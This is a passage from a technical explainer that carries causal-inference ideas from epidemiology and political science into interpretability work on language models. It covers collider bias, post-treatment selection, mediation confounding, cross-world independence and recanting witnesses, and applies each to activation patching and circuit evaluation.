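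The 2006 paper uses causal diagrams to show that the reversal can appear even if smoking does not protect small babies. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele's explanation. A smoker's baby is probably small because of the smoking, but a non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be far more dangerous.

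Suppose smokers and non-smokers each have 10,000 babies, and in each group 100 babies have a serious defect that makes them small and kills 40 of them. The non-smokers' other 9,900 babies have a normal weight and 1 per cent of them die, so 139 die in all. Smoking makes 900 otherwise healthy babies small and doubles their risk of death to 2 per cent, so 148 smokers' babies die. Smoking kills nine babies and saves none, but among small babies the death rate is 40 per cent for non-smokers' babies (40 of 100) and 5.8 per cent for smokers' babies (58 of 1,000).

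Birth weight is a *collider* here, a variable with two causes, and selecting on it creates an association between those causes. All small babies of non-smokers have the defect, but most small babies of smokers don't. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues stress in *Collider stratification bias II* (2024) that the resulting estimate describes no causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data.

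The diagrams show that selection could produce the paradox, but not that selection fully explains it. The same crossover appears when researchers compare twins with single babies or older mothers with younger ones, and epidemiologists still debate the causes. The crossover also affects mediation analysis. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes how pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, can appear to protect babies from death once researchers separate out the effect that runs through premature birth.

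### Experiments that drop participants

Random assignment doesn't prevent post-treatment bias if researchers select participants afterwards. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) reviewed the 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. Of these, 35 (46.7 per cent) conditioned on a variable that the treatment could have changed. Sixteen controlled for such a variable, eleven dropped cases based on one, and eight did both. Nine articles conditioned on a variable that the treatment had affected, according to their own results.

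Montgomery and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the bias. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a randomly chosen half, the biography also said that Donald Trump had listed her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants rated how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale, and then placed her politics on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

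Most participants were Democrats, and the endorsement lowered support by 0.214 points. The researchers then repeated the analysis as if a reviewer had asked whether the effect depended on how close people felt to Eid politically. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257 among participants who placed her within one point of themselves and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest. Both results were statistically significant. Controlling for political distance in a regression shrank the effect to −0.057, which a researcher might have mistaken for the direct effect.

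The endorsement had changed where people placed Eid. Her average rating rose from 3.8 without it to 4.8 with it, so the people who felt close to her differed between the two groups. Their own politics averaged 3.7 in the control group and 4.6 in the endorsement group, so the positive "effect" is partly a difference between moderates and conservatives.

The selecting variable doesn't have to influence the outcome. In a hypothetical example from Montgomery and colleagues, a civics class makes students more interested in politics, but neither the class nor the interest affects whether they vote. Family background affects both interest and voting. Students who remain uninterested after taking the class come disproportionately from poorer families, so comparing only uninterested students makes the class appear to reduce voting.

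Researchers sometimes check whether equal shares of each group pass the selection rule, but equal shares don't rule out the bias, because different kinds of people may pass in each group. Montgomery and colleagues advise measuring attention and other characteristics before the treatment, though they acknowledge that asking people about their politics or identity first can affect how they answer later questions.

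### Keeping the prompts a model answers correctly

Interpretability researchers have a good reason to select prompts by the model's answers, because studying how a model recalls a fact requires prompts on which it does recall the fact. Causal tracing, for example, damages a correct answer and looks for the locations that restore it, so it must start from a correct answer. But if the treatment affects which answers are correct, selecting prompts by correctness is post-treatment selection.

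Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a hint in the prompt raises the logit difference. Half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The model is correct when the logit difference is above zero.

| Prompts included | Without the hint | With the hint | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct answers, each condition filtered separately | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
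| Pairs answered correctly in both conditions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The hint helps on every prompt, and its true average effect is 1.5. But suppose the researcher filters each condition separately, keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly. Without the hint, only easy prompts remain. With it, both kinds remain, because the hint lets the model answer the hard ones too. The average is then 3 without the hint and 2.5 with it, so the hint seems to hurt. As with the babies, the filter has left different mixes in the two groups.

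If the researcher keeps a pair only when the model answers correctly both with and without the hint, the same prompts appear on both sides of the comparison. The result, 1, is right for easy prompts but does not describe hard ones, so the filter has replaced the bias with a narrower population. The same holds for patching, where the clean, corrupted and patched runs all use the same pair, so leaving out a pair removes it from every average.

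Researchers who study people can rarely do this, because they see each person in only one condition and can't tell who would have passed the check in both. For the college study, Raudenbush and Hong proposed looking at people whose skill college would not change, but nobody can directly identify those people. With a network, the researcher can identify the equivalent group by running the model twice. Checking in advance doesn't prime the model, because its weights stay fixed and each run starts afresh.

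Keeping only the pairs where the model gets both prompts right can inflate the average total effect when the two prompts have different right answers. With "The key" and "The keys", the model is right on both only if its logit difference for "is" over "are" is positive on the first prompt and negative on the second. Suppose one pair scores 3 and −2 and another scores 1 and 0.5. Only the first pair passes the filter, so the average total effect rises from 2.75 to 5. The filter amounts to applying Baron and Kenny's first requirement, that there be a total effect, to each pair. It removes pairs on which helpful and harmful heads cancel out, so a head that matters mainly on those pairs will look unimportant.

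The filter should also use only the intact model's answers, so that every head is tested on the same pairs. If the researcher drops pairs whenever a patch makes the output incoherent, each head is tested on its own set of pairs, and the heads that are most disruptive to patch lose the pairs on which patching did the most damage.

### Comparisons that lose the pairing

The bias remains when the researcher filters two groups of prompts separately and then compares them, most obviously when the prompts with and without the hint are different texts. It can occur even if the model is equally accurate in both groups. Suppose that without the hint the model scores 4 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and that with the hint it scores −1 on the first half and 2 on the second. It answers half the prompts correctly either way. The true average effect is −1, but comparing only the correct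 answers gives 2 − 4 = −2.

The same problem can arise when comparing models. Suppose a second model's logit difference is 1.5 higher than the first model's on every prompt, with and without the hint. The second model answers everything correctly, so the filter keeps all its prompts and the average effect is 1.5. For the first model, the filter keeps only the easy prompts, and the average effect is 1. The second model seems to rely more on the hint, although the hint has the same effect on both models for every prompt. The researcher can avoid this by using only the prompts that both models answer correctly, or by using all the prompts.

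Sampled responses are a less obvious case. If a model chooses its words at random, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A researcher who keeps only the correct responses under each condition is therefore comparing different sets of attempts, even though the prompts are the same. Fixing the random draws restores the pairing, because each combination of prompt and draws then gives one response in each condition. Otherwise, the researcher should analyse every response, right or wrong.

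### What circuits miss when the model is wrong

The size of the narrower population depends on the task. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often models chose a wrong answer from a fixed list of candidates. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A small model that completes code documentation was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000. Filtering out the prompts with wrong answers would remove less than 1% of the first set but more than a third of the second.

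Zhang and colleagues tested whether published circuits account for the model's errors. They took Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods, replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations, and checked whether the circuit chose the same answer as the full model, including the same wrong answer when the model made an error. On indirect object identification, the circuits matched the model on 97.3–99.5 per cent of the prompts the model answered correctly and on 11.4–41.7 per cent of its errors. The 26-head circuit recovered about 96 per cent of the average logit difference but reproduced only 15 per cent of the errors. Fewer than one prompt in a hundred was an error, so the average reveals almost nothing about the errors.

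These results show that including a model's errors in the search for a circuit is not enough to make the circuit reproduce them reliably. They don't measure the effect of filtering, because the automated methods searched with both right and wrong answers. For one model on a set of science questions, 38 per cent of the examples used in the search were errors, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections matched 80 per cent of its correct choices and only 54 per cent of its wrong ones. Giving errors half the total weight in one search on indirect object identification raised agreement on errors from 9 to 37 per cent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 99 to 91 per cent.

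Part of the gap arises because models tend to make errors when two answers have nearly the same score, and a small disturbance can then change which one the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally small margin. This removed the gap in some settings with science questions, but gaps remained for every circuit they tested on indirect object identification.

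They then searched for heads missing from the 26-head circuit, treating each head at each position in the sentence as a separate candidate. Adding 63 of these candidates raised agreement from 14 to 75 per cent on 225 errors in a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Restoring any part of a model should make a circuit behave more like the model. Random additions of the same kind did raise agreement, but only to a median of 29 per cent and a maximum of 41.

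In many of these errors, the word for the object being handed over helped mislead the model, although it is irrelevant to the task. The heads that normally steer later heads away from the repeated name also responded to this word. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit switched back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Researchers who studied only correct answers would have had no reason to look for this influence. Zhang and colleagues recommend sorting prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, fixing the two groups before testing any circuit, and reporting the agreement and number of prompts for each group.

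### Prompt pairs that change several things at once

Besides deciding which pairs to keep, researchers have to decide what should differ between the two prompts in a pair. The nutrition course includes advice, a weekly meeting and perhaps a walk to the class. A trial of the whole course can show that it works without showing which part does. Similarly, Trump's endorsement of Eid associated her with him, but it also suggested that she was eminent enough for the country's highest court. Random assignment makes the estimated effect of such a *compound treatment* correct, but the estimate is for the combined effect of everything that changed.

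The two prompts in a patching study can also differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues made their replacement prompts from the same sentence templates but with three different names, so the people changed and no name repeated. The object and the place could change as well. A head's effect may come from any of these differences, and their "snack" test shows that the object sometimes matters.

There is more than one way to change only the names. If Mary and John trade places, the earlier example becomes "John and Mary went to the store; Mary gave a drink to". One name still appears twice, but the right answer changes to John. If three unrelated names replace them, no name repeats and the sentence no longer has a single right answer.

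Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared these designs in GPT-2 small on several tasks. For each task, they ranked all the heads by NIE, the loss from noising a head, and by PIE, the gain from denoising it, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

| Task | What changes between the prompts | Correlation between NIE and PIE rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
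| Indirect object | Two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Later year | The last two digits of the first year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The model and the task are the same in both indirect object rows, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the choice of corrupted prompt. That choice also changes which heads appear to matter. The four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, rank 2nd, 8th, 9th and 22nd by NIE with unrelated names, but all fall outside the top 26 with swapped names. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so patching removes little information about the repetition.

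If a head's activation is identical on the two prompts, replacing one activation with the other does nothing, so the NIE, PIE and interaction are all exactly zero, even if the model depends completely on the head. A researcher who finds no effect has therefore learned only that the head doesn't carry the difference between these two prompts.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the interaction, the gap between NIE and PIE:

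|INT| ≤ (change in the head) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

Each change is the distance between the activations on the two prompts. The curvature measures how sharply the outcome departs from a straight line over the range between the runs. In the product network from the previous section, Y = M × B, the PIE was 0 and the interaction was 1. With a closer corrupted prompt, both inputs go from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The NIE is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the PIE is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the interaction is 0.25. M now has an effect under denoising, even though the network is the same.

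The number of differing words is a poor measure of how close two prompts are. The agreement, gender and year pairs each change one word or number, but their correlations range from 0.996 to 0.513. A correlation can also be low because many heads have effects near zero, so tiny differences reorder them. Researchers can compare both effects on a small sample of pairs before choosing a design.

A closer pair of prompts is not always better. Swapped names give two rankings that agree, but both omit the heads that detect repetition. Unrelated names reveal those heads but mix the effect of removing the repetition with the effect of changing the people. Using both designs is more informative than using either alone, because an induction head that ranks high with unrelated names and low with swapped names probably responds to the repetition rather than to who the people are.

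Researchers can separate a bundle further by changing one feature at a time. For the indirect object task, one set of pairs could change only the object, and another could change only the second "John" to a third name, such as "Paul". Removing the repetition requires changing a word, so the second set also puts a new person in the sentence. Drawing the new name at random for each pair at least keeps the quirks of one name from dominating the average. The separate effects needn't add up to the effect of the whole bundle, for the same reason that the effects of separate heads needn't.

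Circuit searches can return different heads even when the model is doing the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a task in which a model copies a sequence it has already seen, changing only how common the tokens were in the training data. It extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia model and found different connections for common and rare tokens. Repeating the search on new tokens from the same frequency group also produced different circuits. But circuits from one group generally worked on the others, and connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model.

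The researchers also ran their procedure on small networks they had trained to follow different rules under different cues, and there it did detect a difference in function. Their tests could have missed differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy, or differences at particular positions in the text. The method suggests two checks for comparing prompt designs. The first is to repeat the search on new prompts of the same design, to see how much the list of components varies. The second is to run each circuit on the other design's prompts. If each circuit works as well there as on its own prompts, the two lists may describe the same mechanism.

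## Intervening on the component: which confounding problems disappear

In the nutrition trial, a coin toss decides who takes the course, but the participants decide what to eat. People who care more about their health will tend to eat more vegetables and exercise more whether or not they take the course. Concern for health is then a *mediator-outcome confounder* because it affects both diet and, through exercise, heart health. The two will be correlated even if diet does nothing for the heart. Randomising the treatment makes the people who take the course and the people who don't alike on average, but it doesn't do the same for the people who eat well and the people who don't.

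*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) illustrates the resulting error with an example. Suppose weekly quizzes make calculus students study more and get better grades. Alexa's class has quizzes and Siri's doesn't, so without other information one would bet on Alexa to do better in the exam. But suppose both studied for 28 hours, and students who love maths study more. Siri studied that much without quizzes, so she probably loves maths more, and she becomes the better bet. Among students with equal hours, having quizzes predicts a lower grade, even though quizzes help. Study hours are a collider, like birth weight in the previous section, and a regression that includes the mediator makes this same comparison.

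Simonsohn points out that Kenny had discussed the problem in 1981, in work with Charles Judd, but that the 1986 article doesn't mention it.

### A mediator that does nothing

A small system shows how large the error can be:

M = 0.5A + U + e₁

Y = 0.4A + 0.6U + e₂

A coin toss sets the treatment A. U is an unmeasured trait such as concern for health, and e₁ and e₂ are everything else that varies from person to person. U, e₁ and e₂ are independent, each with variance 1. M doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the true indirect effect is 0 and the whole effect of 0.4 is direct.

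The regressions of M on A and of Y on A correctly give a = 0.5 and c = 0.4. The error comes from the regression of Y on A and M together. Within either group, M has variance 2, because it varies with U and e₁, and its covariance with Y is 0.6, because they share only U. The coefficient on M is therefore b = 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, which gives an indirect effect of ab = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and a direct effect of c′ = 0.25. A researcher would report that M accounts for 37.5 per cent of the effect of A on Y, although M plays no part in that effect.

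The missing 0.15 comes from Simonsohn's comparison of two people with the same M, only one of whom had the treatment. The treatment added 0.5 to the treated person's M, so their U + e₁ must be 0.5 lower than the other person's. U and e₁ vary equally, so on average half of this difference, 0.25, is in U, which lowers Y by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

A larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 participants split evenly, the Sobel test would typically give a z of about 5. If the weight of U in the equation for Y is 1.6 instead of 0.6, b becomes 0.8, the indirect effect is 0.4, and c′ is 0, which Baron and Kenny would have called full mediation. Simonsohn's simulation also produces 100 per cent mediation by a variable that mediates nothing. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If each unit of M adds 0.3 to Y while each unit of U subtracts 0.6, the regression gives b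 = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

### The same system as a network

The system is easy to build as a network with four inputs, A, U, e₁ and e₂. One hidden unit computes M from A, U and e₁. The output computes Y from A, U and e₂, and its connection from M has a weight of 0. In a language model, U and the e terms would correspond to features of the text that the researcher isn't studying.

Suppose U = 1, e₁ = 0.2 and e₂ = −0.5. In the clean run, with A = 1, M is 1.7 and Y is 0.5. In the corrupted run, with A = 0, M is 1.2 and Y is 0.1. In the patched run, A is 1 and the researcher sets M to 1.2. Y is still 0.5, so the NIE is 0. Denoising leaves Y at 0.1, so the PIE is also 0.

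Patching also gives the right answer when M affects the output. If the weight from M to the output is 0.3, the clean output is 1.01 and the patched output is 0.86, so the NIE is 0.15, the true value (0.5 × 0.3). The regression would give b = 0.6 and an indirect effect of 0.30, twice the true value.

Across many inputs, the confounder U makes the mediator M and the outcome Y rise and fall together. U can't distort the patched result, because it has the same value in all the runs, and the two values of M that the researcher swaps differ only by what the treatment A contributed. The researcher doesn't need to randomise A either, because the same input goes through the network under both conditions.

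This protection comes from intervening on M, not from M being part of a network. A researcher who only recorded M and Y over thousands of inputs and ran Baron and Kenny's regressions would again find 37.5 per cent mediation. Ranking heads by how closely their activations track the output is open to the same confounding. U must also be the same in both prompts. If the clean prompt has U = 1 and the corrupted prompt has U = 0, the total effect is 1.0 instead of 0.4, because U has become part of the compound treatment.

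### What an estimate from people requires

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can calculate the average indirect effect from observed data under an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. It has two parts, in which C is a set of characteristics measured before treatment and ⊥ means "is independent of":

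- {Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given C
- Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and C

Here a and a′ can each be either treatment condition. Under the first line, the treatment is as good as random among people with the same C, which a coin toss guarantees. Under the second, the mediator is as good as random among people with the same treatment and C. U violates this second assumption in the worked system. Imai and colleagues thought the assumption might be too strong in many applied settings, so they also proposed a sensitivity analysis based on the correlation that an unmeasured confounder would produce.

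If the assumption holds, researchers can estimate the cross-world outcome by reweighting. Suppose 75 per cent of people on the nutrition course eat well, compared with 25 per cent of people not on it. On the course, the average health score is 66 for people who eat well and 50 for people who don't, so the overall average is 0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 50 = 62. To estimate Y(a, M(a′)), the researcher keeps these scores but uses the proportions from the group not on the course, which gives 0.25 × 66 + 0.75 × 50 = 54. The NIE is 62 − 54 = 8, as in the opening example.

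*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) divides the requirements into four. The first three are that there is no confounding between treatment and outcome, between mediator and outcome, or between treatment and mediator. The fourth is *cross-world independence*, which means that the mediator a person would have under one treatment, M(a′), must be independent of the outcomes they would have under the other, Y(a, m). Randomly assigning both treatment and mediator would remove the three kinds of confounding, but no physical experiment can guarantee cross-world independence.

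Two imaginary towns, Northtown and Southtown, show why. In both, half the people eat plenty of vegetables without the course, and everybody does with it. Nobody's heart improves without the course. With the course, half the people improve only if they eat vegetables. The other half take a medicine that vegetables interfere with, so they improve only if they don't eat vegetables.

| Experiment | Result in Northtown | Result in Southtown |
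|---|---|---|
| No course | 50% eat vegetables, 0% improve | 50% eat vegetables, 0% improve |
| Course | 100% eat vegetables, 50% improve | 100% eat vegetables, 50% improve |
| Course, with vegetables assigned | 50% improve | 50% improve |
| Course, with no vegetables assigned | 50% improve | 50% improve |

The towns differ only in who eats vegetables when there is no course. In Northtown, the people whom vegetables help eat them, so if everyone took the course but kept the diet they would have had without it, everyone would improve. The NIE is 50 − 100 = −50 percentage points. In Southtown, the people on the medicine eat them, so nobody would improve in the same situation, and the NIE is 50 − 0 = +50 percentage points. The reweighting formula gives 0 in both towns. None of the four experiments can tell the towns apart, because once people take the course, researchers can't see what they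 would have eaten without it.

If researchers knew who took the medicine, they could include that information in C and solve the problem. The assumption is that no unrecorded characteristic like this exists. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe the assumption as hard to verify and hard to justify from background knowledge. They give a practical example where it fails even though the treatment doesn't affect any confounder.

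### The recanting witness

When the treatment affects a mediator-outcome confounder, recording the confounder isn't enough. Suppose the course makes people drink less alcohol, and drinking affects both what they eat and their hearts. To estimate Y(a, M(a′)), the researcher needs diet to respond to how much the person would drink without the course, and the heart to respond to how much they would drink with it. Drinking has to take two values for the same person. Causal inference researchers call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their testimony.

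*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the general rule, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved. If a causal diagram has no hidden variables, researchers can work out the effect along a chosen set of paths if and only if there is no recanting witness for those paths. When drinking is a recanting witness, they need to know how the same person's drinking with the course relates to their drinking without it, but they observe only one of the two. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) states that this negative result holds even in a causal model that includes cross-world independence assumptions. Researchers can still work out the effect if they make further assumptions. For example, if every effect is linear and the same for everybody, they can multiply the coefficients along each path.

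Every attention head in a transformer has recanting witnesses because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream carries the output of each earlier component both into the head and around it. In a study of people, a recanting witness would prevent researchers from calculating the indirect effect, but in a network they have the witness's values under both inputs and can use path patching to send each value along a different path.

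Take a network in which L = A, M = A + 2L and Y = A + 3L + M. A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Four paths run from A to Y, and L is the witness. The researcher switches the paths to their corrupted values one after another:

| Output receives | Y | Drop | Path responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean values throughout | 7 | | |
| Corrupted A | 6 | 1 | A → Y |
| Corrupted A and L | 3 | 3 | A → L → Y |
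| The same, with M computed from clean A and corrupted L | 1 | 2 | A → L → M → Y |
| Corrupted values throughout | 0 | 1 | A → M → Y |

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) applies the same sequence to studies of people. Under standard assumptions, researchers can estimate every row except the middle one, where M keeps its clean value while the output receives the corrupted L. They would learn that the two paths through L contribute 5 units in total, but not how much each contributes. In a network, researchers can compute the middle row with one more run.

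Researchers can therefore compute a head's NIE despite the witness, but the witness is why the NIE can include the interaction described earlier.

### Two runs and a patch

Researchers can observe the cross-world outcome Y(a, M(a′)) directly by patching M from the corrupted run into a clean run. They don't need to assume anything about how M(a′) relates to the other outcomes, because the patch uses that prompt's own M(a′). If Northtown and Southtown were two sets of prompt pairs, the patched runs would give −50 for one and +50 for the other.

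The closest human equivalent would be to let someone live without the course, record their diet, go back in time, and enrol them in the course while keeping them on that diet. A crossover trial comes near to this by putting each participant through both conditions. But by the second period the participant is older, remembers the first, and may have formed new habits. Researchers have to assume that these changes don't affect the results. They don't need that assumption for a network, because each run starts afresh.

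*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) describes another condition, *consistency*. The outcome must be the same whether the mediator takes the value it would have had under a′ or somebody sets it to that value. This may not hold for people, since someone who chooses to eat vegetables may benefit differently from someone whose doctor insists on them. A network's later layers receive only the activation's numerical values, so a patched activation has the same effect as an identical one that the head computed itself, all else being equal.

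### Which variable came first

Mediation analysis also goes wrong when the supposed outcome causes the mediator. Suppose the course improves people's hearts by some other means, and people with healthier hearts have more energy to cook. For instance, let Y = 0.4A + e₂ and M = Y + e₁, where e₁ and e₂ each have variance 1. Regression gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, so the indirect effect appears to be 0.2, or half the total, even though diet has no effect on the heart.

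Researchers can't see this error in the coefficients, so the order of measurement matters. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (Rizzo, Cashin and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 health studies published between 2017 and 2019 that used mediation analysis. Of these, 32 (64 per cent) measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, and only 12 measured the mediator after the exposure and before the outcome. Fewer than a third considered mediator-outcome confounders, and five stated the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion. Randomised trials are not necessarily better. In a review of trials that Rizzo and colleagues cite, 57 per cent did not report adjusting for mediator-outcome confounders.

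The wiring of a neural network determines the direction of causation within a single run. But a model writes a response one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next run, so an activation in layer nine can influence layer five one token later. A researcher who averages a component's activations over a whole response and relates the average to whether the response was rude may be measuring the consequences of a rude word near the beginning. They can avoid this by patching a particular layer at a particular token and measuring only what comes afterwards.

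### What the older fields can do without a patch

Psychologists and epidemiologists have good ways to handle confounding, and some would remove it completely from the worked example. If they know from theory that concern for health (U) matters, they can measure it and include it in the regression, and b becomes 0. But if their questionnaire measures U with as much random error as real variation, b falls only to 0.2, and the mediator still appears to carry 25 per cent of the effect.

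Repeated measurement can help even when nobody has measured U. Suppose researchers record M and Y before and after the course. If U is a stable trait with the same influence both times, subtracting the earlier values removes that influence, and the changes in M and Y are unrelated within each group. The correction fails if U changes, for instance because a heart attack in the family makes some participants more careful halfway through the study.

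Other researchers make weaker claims that they can support. Andrews and Didelez review bounds, which give the range of effects compatible with the data without assuming cross-world independence. For the two towns, the range would run from −50 to +50 points. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, which the reweighting formula's estimate of 0 would have hidden. Researchers can also change the estimand, and consider giving each person a diet drawn at random from the people who didn't take the course instead of the diet they would have had without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that the usual formulas still apply to modified definitions and no longer need cross-world independence. The new estimand describes a policy that somebody could carry out, but not how much of the course's effect each person received through diet.

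The strongest reply is to experiment on the mediator. If researchers assigned M at random in the worked example, they would correctly find that it had no effect on Y. In practice, it is hard to change diet and nothing else. For example, a free weekly box of vegetables also saves participants money and perhaps a trip to the shops. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) calls such experiments a step in the right direction, but warns that some threats remain and recommends a programme of experiments designed for the purpose. Simonsohn mentions a later proposal by Bullock and Green to use several manipulations that move the mediator by different amounts, which would let researchers check whether the outcome moves in proportion.

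### Does topic confound toxicity?

Some researchers dispute that interventions on a network escape confounding. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that the topic of a conversation distorts the search for components responsible for toxic language. Politics, for example, attracts more insults than most subjects, so a component that responds to politics may look responsible for toxicity. They say that existing methods, including activation patching, do not account for the effect of topic.

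Their alternative reweights recorded responses instead of patching activations. They ran two small language models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, on prompts from a dataset of text that tends to provoke toxic continuations, and recorded every MLP's activations as the models wrote. GPT-4 then labelled 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's responses and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. To estimate how much of the effect of changing the prompt runs through an MLP, they reweighted the toxic responses, with weights that depend on how strongly the recorded activation is associated with the actual prompt compared with another prompt from the dataset. A version of the weights that includes topic is meant to remove the influence of topic.

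Adjusting for topic spread the estimated responsibility for toxicity more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it seemed. But their unadjusted baseline was their own weighting method without the topic variable, so the comparison shows that estimates from recorded activations change when researchers adjust for topic, not that patching would have given the unadjusted answer.

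Their causal diagram includes an arrow from topic to the toxicity of the response that bypasses the prompt. But a language model receives only the text, so topic can affect its output only through the prompt. The arrow could describe the labelling instead, if GPT-4 were more likely to judge a political response toxic. When a researcher patches an MLP during a run, the prompt and its topic stay the same, so topic can't create a false effect for the MLP as U did in the regression.

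Topic still matters when choosing prompts. If all the toxic prompts are about politics and all the harmless ones are about gardening, the treatment is compound because it changes topic as well as toxicity. The researcher should instead pair toxic and harmless prompts on the same topic.

Fotouhi and colleagues adjusted for the prompts by sorting them into three clusters, whose toxicity rates were 8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 per cent for Bloomz and 5.9, 4.8 and 5.0 per cent for Phi-3-mini. Three clusters can't capture everything in a prompt that affects both an MLP and the response, so the adjustment resembles the noisy questionnaire for U. But a finer adjustment would leave less independent variation to compare, because the method needs different prompts to be able to produce the same activation, and a network's activations follow deterministically from its prompt. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge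 this risk and reduce it by compressing the prompt descriptions and the activations, which had up to 3,072 dimensions, to 25 dimensions each.

Their approach has the advantages of needing only one run per prompt and never forcing the network into a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. They call their experiments preliminary and leave to future work a test of whether masking the identified components reduces toxicity. That test would be an intervention, and comparing its results with those of patching on same-topic pairs would show which method had found the right MLPs.

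### Whether a patched run is a counterfactual

Researchers also disagree about what kind of causal evidence patching provides. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it supports claims about interventions but not about counterfactuals. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or whether an activation and an outcome go together. The second is intervention, or what happens when somebody changes the activation, usually on average over a set of prompts. The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular past case if the activation had been different.

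Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking what it would have written if its layer-five activation had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first infers from the observed run all the background factors that produced it, which Pearl calls abduction, then changes the activation, and finally predicts the output while holding the background factors fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching carries out only the second step, because it has no structural model from which to infer and fix those factors. They think that researchers often present interventional results in counterfactual language, and they also annotated the claims in 50 papers to look for this tendency.

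*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead treats a network, together with the distribution of its inputs, as a complete structural causal model, in which the variables are the activations and the arrows are the connections between them. Researchers have full access to this system and can intervene on it however they like. On this view, they already have the structure that Joshi and colleagues find missing.

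The two positions conflict less once we specify what the counterfactual is about. When the outcome is the logit difference on a fixed prompt, the prompt is the only background factor. The researcher knows it exactly, so abduction requires no inference, and the patched run holds it fixed. The patched output therefore meets Joshi and colleagues' own definition of a counterfactual, which is the output under an intervention with all other external factors unchanged. In the same sense, Y(a, M(a′)) is a counterfactual for that pair of inputs.

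The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept. Knowing the Colosseum activation exactly doesn't show that layer five represents location. The activation may carry other differences between the two buildings, and the wiring diagram has no variable labelled "location". A researcher needs evidence connecting the activation to location before saying what the model would have written if it had represented the tower as being in Rome. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that full access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same interventions.

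Sampling text adds a background factor that isn't in the prompt. When a model writes a response, a separate program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model can begin its answer with one of three words, and patching a head changes their probabilities as follows.

| First word | Original run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Maybe | 0.3 | 0.3 |
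| Sorry | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The interventional result is exact, and patching raises the chance of "Sorry" from 20 to 50 per cent. But suppose the original response began with "Maybe", and the researcher asks how it would have begun with the patch in place. The answer depends on how the program turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a word, even when the probabilities are the same. If the program lists the words in the order of the table, "Maybe" covers the numbers from 0.5 to 0.8 in the original run, and those same numbers all give "Sorry" in the patched run. If it lists "Maybe" first, the word covers 0 to 0.3 in both runs, so the response would still have begun with "Maybe".

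A researcher who has the sampling program and its random numbers can replay the response with the same draws. With only the text, they would have to infer the draws, as in Joshi and colleagues' account of abduction. Even a replay becomes hard to interpret when the response is long, because once one word changes, every later draw applies to a different text. For a claim about how often a model refuses or insults someone, the researcher can estimate the change in the rate without a replay, using many samples with and without the patch.

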